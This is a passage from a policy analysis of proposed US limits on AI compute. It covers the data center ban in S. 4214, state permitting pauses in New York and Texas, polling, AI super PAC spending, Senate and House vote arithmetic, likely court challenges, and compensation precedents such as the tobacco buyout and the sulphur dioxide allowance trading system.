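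A site would count as an AI data center if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also count, regardless of its use, if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either liquid cooling or racks that could each take at least 20 kilowatts. The ban would still apply to a smaller site if a court decided that its AI work was "at scale". Owners could not avoid the ban by dividing a campus into small buildings, because the bill counts connected sites under common control together.

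The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. The government would have to review and approve AI products before release, which amounts to licensing. Congress would also have to adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them.

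The list includes something for environmentalists, unions and people who fear superintelligence, which helps recruit supporters but makes the ban hard to end. A later Congress could ignore the list and repeal the ban with an ordinary law, though a minority of senators could filibuster the repeal. Enforcement looks weaker because the bill sets no fines, though the Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

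S. 4214 would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, states that the purpose is to promote global coordination on AI safety. Probably no country has laws that meet all the bill's requirements, so at first the ban would cover nearly every foreign buyer.

S. 4214 would hurt Nvidia more than most building bans would. It forbids upgrades and counts server racks as part of the data center, so owners probably could not replace old chips with new ones. Adding the export ban would bring Nvidia's losses close to those under a freeze on chips. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will expire in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

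### New York's order

New York adopted the first statewide pause on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing certain permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. Projects can go ahead if the agency accepted their applications as complete before 14 July, or if they need only local permits. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, the order also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

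In June the legislature had passed a stricter rule, a one-year moratorium with a threshold of 20 megawatts, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, expects her to veto it. As with the RAISE Act, the governor has preferred a milder rule than the one legislators passed.

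New York's pause can affect only a small part of the industry. Virginia, the largest market, had 11,275 megawatts of operating data centers. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* notes that a moratorium there or in another big market would matter much more.

### Texas's two pauses

Texas is the second-largest data center market. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had long courted the industry, told regulators to audit every data center waiting to connect to the main state grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new power connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. It also suspended its first group study of large new users, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Operating data centers were unaffected. The Texas Tribune's *Texas data center projects must stop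 until state audits them* (2026) reports that the pause also did not cover sites that generate their own power or places outside ERCOT's region, such as El Paso. Sid Miller, the state agriculture commissioner, dismissed Abbott's directive as empty talk ("all hat and no cattle").

On 21 September Abbott added a halt to environmental permits. In October, campaigners found that the environmental agency had still approved some construction permits. The agency said it then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). It was issuing permits again by 16 November, less than two weeks after Abbott lost re-election, according to Mesa's *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (2026). One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion gas-powered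 data center, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*.

The grid pause may have outlasted the permit halt, since National Law Review reports that nobody had found a notice lifting the pause by 28 November. Many of the projects that the pause is said to have frozen will never be built. Press accounts often give a total of 1,800 projects needing 474 gigawatts, which is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. In September ERCOT placed only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from the first study.

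The audit did produce information. Earlier in the year, the state's utility regulator surveyed 377 companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, The Texas Tribune reports. After the freeze, 93% of 465 projects answered ERCOT, evidently because the government could refuse them a power connection. The audit also asked who owned each site, which a compute regulator would need to know.

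### Local bans and promises

Many other pauses are local or have only been promised. At least 18 Colorado cities and towns have adopted moratoriums, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026). Hill County in Texas adopted one in May 2026 but rescinded it a month later, after a developer sued for $100 million. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised an order on her first day, and legislators there are discussing an 18-month ban, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The Institute for Energy Research's *China, America’s Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers*, which opposes pauses, reports that the governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia have also called for them. Several of these pauses would depend on executive orders, which a governor can withdraw as easily as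 Abbott restarted permits.

### From megawatts to chips

Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, ran 200,000 chips on about 300 megawatts. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so a 20-megawatt site could run about 13,000 chips. The table applies this ratio to each threshold and to six buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 618 megawatts (cited in Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The table treats every chip as an H100 running at the working speed used for the training thresholds.

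| Site | Megawatts | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for a run like Grok 4's (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 threshold | 20 | 13,000 | 7 months | 3 years |
| New York order | 50 | 33,000 | 3 months | 14 months |
| Texas grid pause | 75 | 50,000 | 2 months | 10 months |
| Colossus | 300 | 200,000 | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Six Abilene buildings | 618 | 412,000 | 1 week | 5 weeks |

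Colossus is four times the Texas threshold and 15 times the one in S. 4214. Any of the three thresholds would therefore cover a new cluster built for frontier training, along with many sites far too small for that. But a 20-megawatt site could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar superintelligence bill, in about three weeks. A developer could also link several sites. Ten sites of 49 megawatts, each just under New York's limit, would hold about 327,000 chips, though training across long distances is harder than in one place.

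### Would a ban slow frontier AI?

A ban would do little at first because developers could keep using the chips they already have. In 100 days, the chips in the six Abilene buildings could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, nearly three times the estimate for training Grok 4. Chips newer than the H100 would do more with the same power. A developer could also move chips from serving customers to research. The AI Futures Project's fixed shares would prevent that, but a ban on new data centers would not.

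Most pauses also spare approved projects. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has said she doesn't think she can stop those projects, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Her promise of a moratorium has builders hurrying to get permits before she takes office in January, Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports. Arizona had a similar rush when it suspended a tax break for data centers. State officials approved 107 applications before the suspension began, according to the state's attorney general, whom Boan quotes in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*. S. 4214 would avoid this problem by stopping unfinished work, but owners of half-built sites would have a strong incentive to sue.

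Developers can get around a grid pause by generating their own electricity. Kern finds that the Texas projects under construction tend to have their own power and a customer. Epoch estimates that the last two Abilene buildings began operating around 1 November, during the grid pause, though Oracle, which is supplying the campus, has not confirmed this. S. 4214 would close this route because it applies regardless of the power source.

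A state ban mostly sends companies to other states, and a national one would send them abroad. The export ban in S. 4214 addresses the move abroad, but it depends on American officials tracking chips that factories in Asia make and foreign companies install. Canada or the Gulf states might welcome the investment, and China would keep building with its own chips. The Institute for Energy Research cites competition with China as a reason to reject moratoriums altogether.

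Better chips weaken any limit set in megawatts. If chips did 40% more work per watt each year, owners could double a site's computing power in about two years by replacing its equipment, without using more electricity. Better algorithms would add to the gain. S. 4214 limits the gain from better chips by banning upgrades, but state permit pauses generally let owners replace the chips in existing buildings.

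State bans would barely slow frontier AI unless most of the states with large data center markets adopted them together. A national ban on construction and upgrades could slow it substantially after a year or two. A developer that wanted ten times as much compute as its last training run would have to use the same chips for ten times as long, or divert chips that serve its customers.

### A blunt rule with many supporters

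In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe broad bans on new data centers as a "poorly-reasoned" response that a backlash against AI might produce. They worry most about AI systems that automate AI research, and would respond to a dangerous level of such automation by giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. A ban on new data centers could do the opposite, because it would make computing scarcer for hospitals and small businesses, while a developer determined to stay ahead could reserve its own chips for research.

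Campaigners answer that voters already want this limit. The Common Dreams advocacy article *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centers in their communities. More than 500 organisations have called for a national moratorium. The article also argues that Democrats should support a ban on superintelligence, and notes that 79% of voters in the same poll considered safety more important than innovation in AI.

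The objection is right about what a ban would do, but the campaigners have a point that opposition to data centers brings people to county meetings in a way that fixed shares of compute for safety research would not. Still, a voter who opposes a data center nearby may not object to one in another state, and the poll did not ask about limits on training.

### What would satisfy the neighbours

A cap on training runs would do little for someone who lives next to a data center, because the building makes the same noise and uses much the same power whether its chips train a new model or answer customers' questions. A data center that paid for its own electricity and recycled its water could also satisfy its neighbors and still be used to train a dangerous model.

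Politicians who want moratoriums often make this distinction. Junie Joseph, who is drafting Colorado's statewide ban, told KUNC that "the concern is not about the technology itself". Hinojosa wants union labour and an end to secrecy agreements (Bickerton 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). New York's order exempts research computing, and Colorado's governor-elect is open to tax incentives for data centers in towns that are losing coal plants. In Washington state, Governor Bob Ferguson has backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups still want a moratorium (Sundberg 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

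Congress has argued mainly about who should pay for the grid. The House passed a bill 417–3, but Senate Democrats blocked it in September because it only asked state regulators to consider charging large users for grid upgrades. In November the Senate voted 73–25 to take up a stronger bill, according to *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate later passed that bill 62–33, but the House had not yet acted when TechRadar published *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). The bill would make data centers above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of supplying them with power. It would also speed up approval of energy projects, which could make it easier to build more data centers.

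Sanders has sponsored both the building ban and the superintelligence ban, and some environmental campaigners now support both. They could bring organisers and experience to a campaign for a training cap. But most residents and local politicians in the coalition would probably settle for lower bills, protected water supplies and a say over the site, perhaps with annual payments like those Illinois legislators are negotiating.

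That worries some of the people who started the campaigns. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed New Mexico's moratorium when colleagues called it dead on arrival, told KRWG that politicians who had helped bring in a huge data center were now joining the cause to weaken it. In Texas, it may take little to end a pause in 2027. Hinojosa has promised to keep her pause in place until the legislature passes new protections, and Energy News Beat reports that a majority of state senators have already signed on to a bill with rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks.

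## Voters, campaign money and the votes needed in Washington

Large majorities of Americans want AI to develop more slowly. But pollsters have mostly asked about speed in general, and members of Congress have to vote on a specific rule, whose drawbacks its opponents will advertise.

### Slower, but not stopped

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", as did about half of Republicans. Around eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

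CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, a few days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Most wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be harder under a cap that applied only to American companies. Of the rules considered here, only an agreement that also slowed China could satisfy both wishes.

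In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred careful AI development, to manage the risks, or rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But only 24% wanted Congress to oversee AI, and 28% wanted to leave it to the technology industry. The answers might be different after the security failures of 2026.

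Press accounts of these polls don't mention any question about compute licences or a limit on training. Support for a specific cap could be much lower than support for slowing down, because "careful" and "slower" don't suggest any drawbacks, while opponents of a cap would talk about retirement savings, construction jobs and Chinese competition. Advocacy groups' polls can be even less informative. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support "AI safety", which could mean anything from incident reporting to a ban.

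It is also unclear how many votes the issue changes. In NBC's exit poll on 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. NBC also asked voters to pick the country's most important problem from a list of six that did not include AI. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026).

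CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican senator could therefore vote for some limit on AI without offending most constituents, but would probably also keep the seat after voting against it.

### What the AI groups spent

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, led the AI industry's campaigning in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,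 2026). Amodei gave Public First $1 million but opposes compute caps, so the group's election wins don't amount to support for a cap.

Published totals for "AI money" range from about $50 million to $250 million because they count different groups and races.

| Total | Who spent it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Primaries |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | Whole election cycle |
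| Over $63 million | Public First | Whole cycle, by its own count |
| $79 million | AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats |
| $166 million | Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC | Whole cycle |
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI companies | The midterms |

The largest figure, in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes Fairshake's $166 million. The remaining $84 million is close to the $79 million that White's tracker gives for AI super PACs alone. The figures NDTV Profit reports for the two networks add up to $117 million. Part of the gap between that total and White's is spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Public First's own figure may also include costs that a count of spending on particular candidates would leave out.

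Even the higher total was modest for an American election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### Why the win rates mislead

Of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, 41 (85%) won, though two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the count. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 (59%) won. The comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it spread its money widely and gave much of it to candidates in safe seats.

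Suppose a group backs 38 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 42 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which buys or rewards loyalty and improves the group's record.

White found in *Election results*, a tally from election night, that groups spending cryptocurrency and AI money got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But 28% of the dollars went to the losing side, because the groups spent most where the result was in doubt.

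The industry's losses in November can also mislead. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning, at a cost of $74.7 million. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on Ohio's Senate race. AI groups mostly stayed out of close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

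Their largest spending in a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Republicans also lost a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. Voters across the country were angry about prices, the war with Iran and corruption, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, so Graham's loss may not have been due to a backlash against AI. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First had spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who lost in November.

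### The defeat of Alex Bores

A primary avoids the problem of the national swing because the candidates belong to the same party. The AI groups spent more on the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan than on any other primary. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

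The result suggests that campaign spending could deter legislators from proposing AI regulation. A state legislator considering a compute bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising in a later campaign, and few could count on an ally with $15 million to respond. This deterrence is difficult to measure, because a deterred legislator never introduces the bill. The result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation, or even that the attacks decided the race, since Bores had nearly twice as much AI money on his side.

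There is also some evidence against it. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats in November with help from Public First. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to Leading the Future's defeat of Bores that the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to the group. In October, Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future still finished the campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

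Money doesn't guarantee a politician's vote either. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among the group's largest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Donors may still gain access to the members they support, which would help them weaken a bill or delay it in committee.

### How many Republicans a compute rule needs

From January 2027, Democrats will control 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 260 of the 435 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans are favoured in both of the Louisiana House runoffs on 12 December. If they win both, Democrats will have a House majority of 260 to 175.

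A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member votes, so Democrats could pass one alone even if 42 of them voted against it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, so all 56 Democrats and four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. If every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 of the 44 Republican senators and 30 of the 175 Republican representatives.

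A treaty also needs two-thirds of the senators voting, which again means 11 Republicans. But the president has to negotiate and ratify it, so Congress can't use a treaty to impose a verified pause on a president who doesn't want one. The House doesn't vote on treaties, but any law or spending needed to carry one out would have to pass both chambers.

These totals assume that no Democrat defects, and each one who does has to be replaced by a Republican.

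| Democrats voting no | Republican senators for 60 votes | Republican senators for 67 votes | Republican representatives for 290 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 11 | 30 |
| About 10% (6 senators, 26 representatives) | 10 | 17 | 56 |
| 25% (14 senators, 65 representatives) | 18 | 25 | 95 |

In the last row, an override would require votes from more than half of the president's party in both chambers. That seems out of reach unless many Republicans change their minds.

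Mandatory incident reporting might lose very few Democratic votes. A compute cap would probably lose many more, because building trades unions, local governments and technology companies all have influence in the party. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus about what a final bill should contain. The leading ideas were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency. AI legislation also competes for time with the Democrats' plans on health care and the cost of living.

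Republicans Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have sponsored AI safety bills, so it is easy to imagine them supplying two of the four extra votes a moderate measure would need. But the Senate blocked one moderate measure in September, Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut down their systems (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

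Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who considers a slowdown essential, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. But he doubts that two-thirds of Congress would support rules strong enough to slow the AI race. His doubt is more credible because he presumably wants such rules to pass.

A Senate majority could weaken the filibuster by changing how the chamber applies its rules. It could also use budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending. A tax on large training runs might qualify, but a licence or a cap almost certainly would not. The president could still veto a bill passed by either method.

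### Trump's opposition in autumn 2026

President Trump repeatedly opposed limits on AI between September and November 2026. On 14 September he called the push for guardrails a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to WPLG's *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). MeriTalk reports that he also called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" that day, claimed that the government already had enough authority over AI companies, and wrote that the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. At the United Nations on 22 September he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

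Later that month Trump signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies, but its measures, such as internal and external auditors, were voluntary. On 6 November, three days after his party lost Congress, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI. He added that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*.

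Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won. He softened a little on 20 November, saying he might work with them on health care, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). He made no similar offer on limits to AI.

Sanders thinks the president could still be persuaded. He told NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Trump's reversals on chip exports give that hope some basis, and his Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June. If he objects mainly to rules he doesn't control, he might accept a discretionary power more readily than a fixed limit.

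The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, which answers to the president, order a company to slow down or shut off its AI system after a serious incident. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

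The bill would still be far from a compute cap, because the department could act only after an incident. It also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began in an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, wants to pass it before the current Congress ends. In January he becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat, which will help if he has to reintroduce the bill.

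### Supporters and critics of the Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI, has more support among activists and some AI workers than in Congress. The Los Angeles Times reports that its public supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who was speaking for himself. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for her party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress. In the first week of December, the group Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and will cost at least $1 million.

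Some groups that share the sponsors' fears have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary", according to Roll Call. He backs the Kill Switch Act instead. Votes in Congress may divide the same way, since members who want to act on AI will have milder bills to support.

The main objection is about China. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American companies and expect China to follow. Some people in the technology industry have also objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

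Casar replies that the country should seek a verifiable treaty at the same time. He also argues that a pause would slow China by itself, because Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones. This is partly plausible, since a pause would deprive them of better American models to copy, but they could continue their own research and close the gap.

The bill will expire with the current Congress in January. Sanders told NPR that he would introduce several AI bills in 2027 and still wanted a ban on superintelligence.

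### Ways around a veto

Congress could attach an AI provision to a bill that the president badly needs, such as the annual defense bill or a government funding bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it left in place a law that protects websites from liability for what users post, and Congress overrode him. But defense bills can win two-thirds majorities because their drafters tend to leave out provisions that would divide supporters, and a compute cap would divide them.

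Narrower measures have a better chance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2026 members of both parties were trying to put stricter controls on chip exports to China into the defense bill. Wiblin suggests more money for the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Neither measure would limit an American training run, but they could help develop the trained staff a licensing system would need and the officials who could track hardware under a chip limit.

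Existing executive powers offer a second route, but only if the president is willing to use them. Trump's claim that the government already has enough authority is partly true, as Anthropic's experience in June showed. Supporters of a cap could ask the next president to use the same powers in 2029, but rules made this way would be as easy to revoke as Biden's reporting requirement was.

State governments could act sooner than Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states. States can regulate companies that do business there even if they train their models elsewhere, as California and New York already do. Wiblin wants California to take major steps while Congress is unable to. But Newsom and Hochul both removed the strictest parts of their states' AI bills, so Democratic governors won't necessarily support a compute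 cap.

The Trump administration has been trying to deter state AI laws since December 2025, when an executive order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some of these laws as pre-empted, or overridden, by federal law. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). He has the stronger argument against the executive order, which is not a statute. Even so, a lawsuit may have an effect before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued.

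Congress itself could do more to limit state AI laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would prevent states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties don't include a compute cap, so a state cap might survive. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand, and Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than the federal government.

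Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Committees can subpoena documents and call executives to testify under oath. Wiblin's suggested questions include which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training and how much compute they are using. The answers would give legislators the figures they need to set a threshold, and would show whether companies that ask for limits observe those limits themselves.

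Democrats have not settled who would run the hearings. Some incoming committee chairs oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee, lost the party's leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December.

### Challenges in court

If a compute rule became law, some company would probably sue to stop it. Apart from claims for compensation, the likely arguments concern the government's authority, free speech, vague wording and the limits of state power.

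A regulator that imposed a cap under an old statute would be most vulnerable to the claim that it lacked the authority to do so. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. A new statute that set the limit itself, for example at 10^26 operations, would largely avoid this problem. If the statute let a department choose the number, challengers could argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. Writing the number into the statute is therefore the safest option in court but the hardest to update, because only Congress can change it.

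Developers might also argue that training or publishing a model is speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel found that encryption code was protected expression and that a licensing rule for exporting it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent. A cap on computing operations applies regardless of what a model outputs, which should make it easier to defend than a licensing requirement for publishing a model's weights.

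Vague wording is especially risky in the Sanders–Casar bill because a criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. A developer can calculate whether a run will exceed 10^25 operations, but would find it much harder to know in advance whether a model will have the capacity to deceive people, one of the characteristics the bill would ban. Judges would look closely at that clause because the bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years.

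A company could challenge a state compute cap as an unconstitutional burden on interstate trade. That argument became weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California animal-welfare law that mostly affected pig farmers in other states. But a compute cap would have even larger effects outside the state, and a federal court might see it as interfering with foreign policy if the state justified it by the need for an international pause.

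Companies can benefit from a lawsuit they eventually lose, because a judge who thinks they are likely to win can suspend the rule while the case continues. If a suspension lasted two years and the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a training run at the legal limit would by then produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation when the law passed.

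## What payments and concessions could win acceptance

A compute rule could gain votes in Congress if the companies, workers and counties that stand to lose from it received something in return. The winners can afford to compensate the losers only if the winners gain more from the rule than the losers lose. The losers must also believe that the compensation will come.

Companies will demand more compensation if they doubt it will be paid. Suppose a rule would cost a group of companies $10 billion, and they see an even chance that a later Congress will honour a promise to compensate them. A promise of $10 billion is then worth $5 billion to them, so they would demand a promise of $20 billion. In general, if *L* is the loss and *p* the chance of payment, the promise must be at least *L*/*p*, and those who gain from the rule will refuse if that is more than the rule is worth to them. The economist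 Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that many bargains that could benefit everyone fail in this way, because whoever holds political power can break a promise and no higher authority can enforce it.

The winners' gain from a compute rule is mostly a lower chance of catastrophe, which is hard to value because nobody can measure how much a rule would lower that chance. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.7 million in 2024. If a rule cut the chance of an AI disaster that would kill 100,000 Americans by one percentage point, it would save 1,000 lives on average, worth $13.7 billion. If it cut the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 34,000 American lives on average, worth $466 billion. A rule that cost $100 billion would cost more than its benefits were worth in the first case, but less in the second.

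Even a large gain in safety produces no money to compensate companies such as Nvidia. Voters benefit from a slightly lower chance of dying, but each would rather other people paid for it. The money would have to come from taxes, borrowing or a levy on AI, and each of these creates new losers who know exactly what they are paying.

### Four precedents

For decades, federal quotas limited how much tobacco American farmers could sell and kept prices high. The Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004 abolished the quotas. Quota owners received $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota and growers received $3, in ten annual instalments. The payments totalled about $9.6 billion, which the government collected from tobacco manufacturers and importers. Farmers could sell their right to the instalments to a bank for a lump sum, so they didn't have to rely on Congress to keep paying for ten years.

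The tobacco companies could afford to pay because they would get cheaper leaf. A compute cap has no comparable group of rich beneficiaries to fund payments. The buyout also removed a limit on production, whereas a compute rule would impose one. The Senate had tied the buyout to new powers for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, but House and Senate negotiators dropped those powers and kept the payments. Congress did not grant the powers until 2009. Anyone who offers the AI industry money in exchange for a limit would need to keep both in the same bill until it passes.

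The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act compensated companies that stood to lose from them, without spending much public money. They aimed to cut annual emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, mostly at power plants. The government created allowances that each let the holder emit one ton. It gave nearly all of them free to existing plants, largely according to the fuel they had burned in 1985–87, and held back about 2.8% for auction. From 2000 the cap was 8.95 million tons a year. At $150 a ton, roughly the price in the late 1990s, a year's allowances were worth about $1.3 billion.

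*The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) describes how legislators added special provisions for particular states and plants to the law capping sulphur dioxide emissions. Coal miners did less well. By one vote, the Senate rejected a plan from Robert Byrd of West Virginia to compensate them, and the final law authorised $250 million over five years for workers who lost their jobs. Power companies could meet the cap with known methods, such as burning low-sulphur coal or fitting scrubbers, and instruments measured their emissions. A ton of sulphur dioxide does much the same harm from one year to the next, whereas a training run of a given size produces a more capable model each year.

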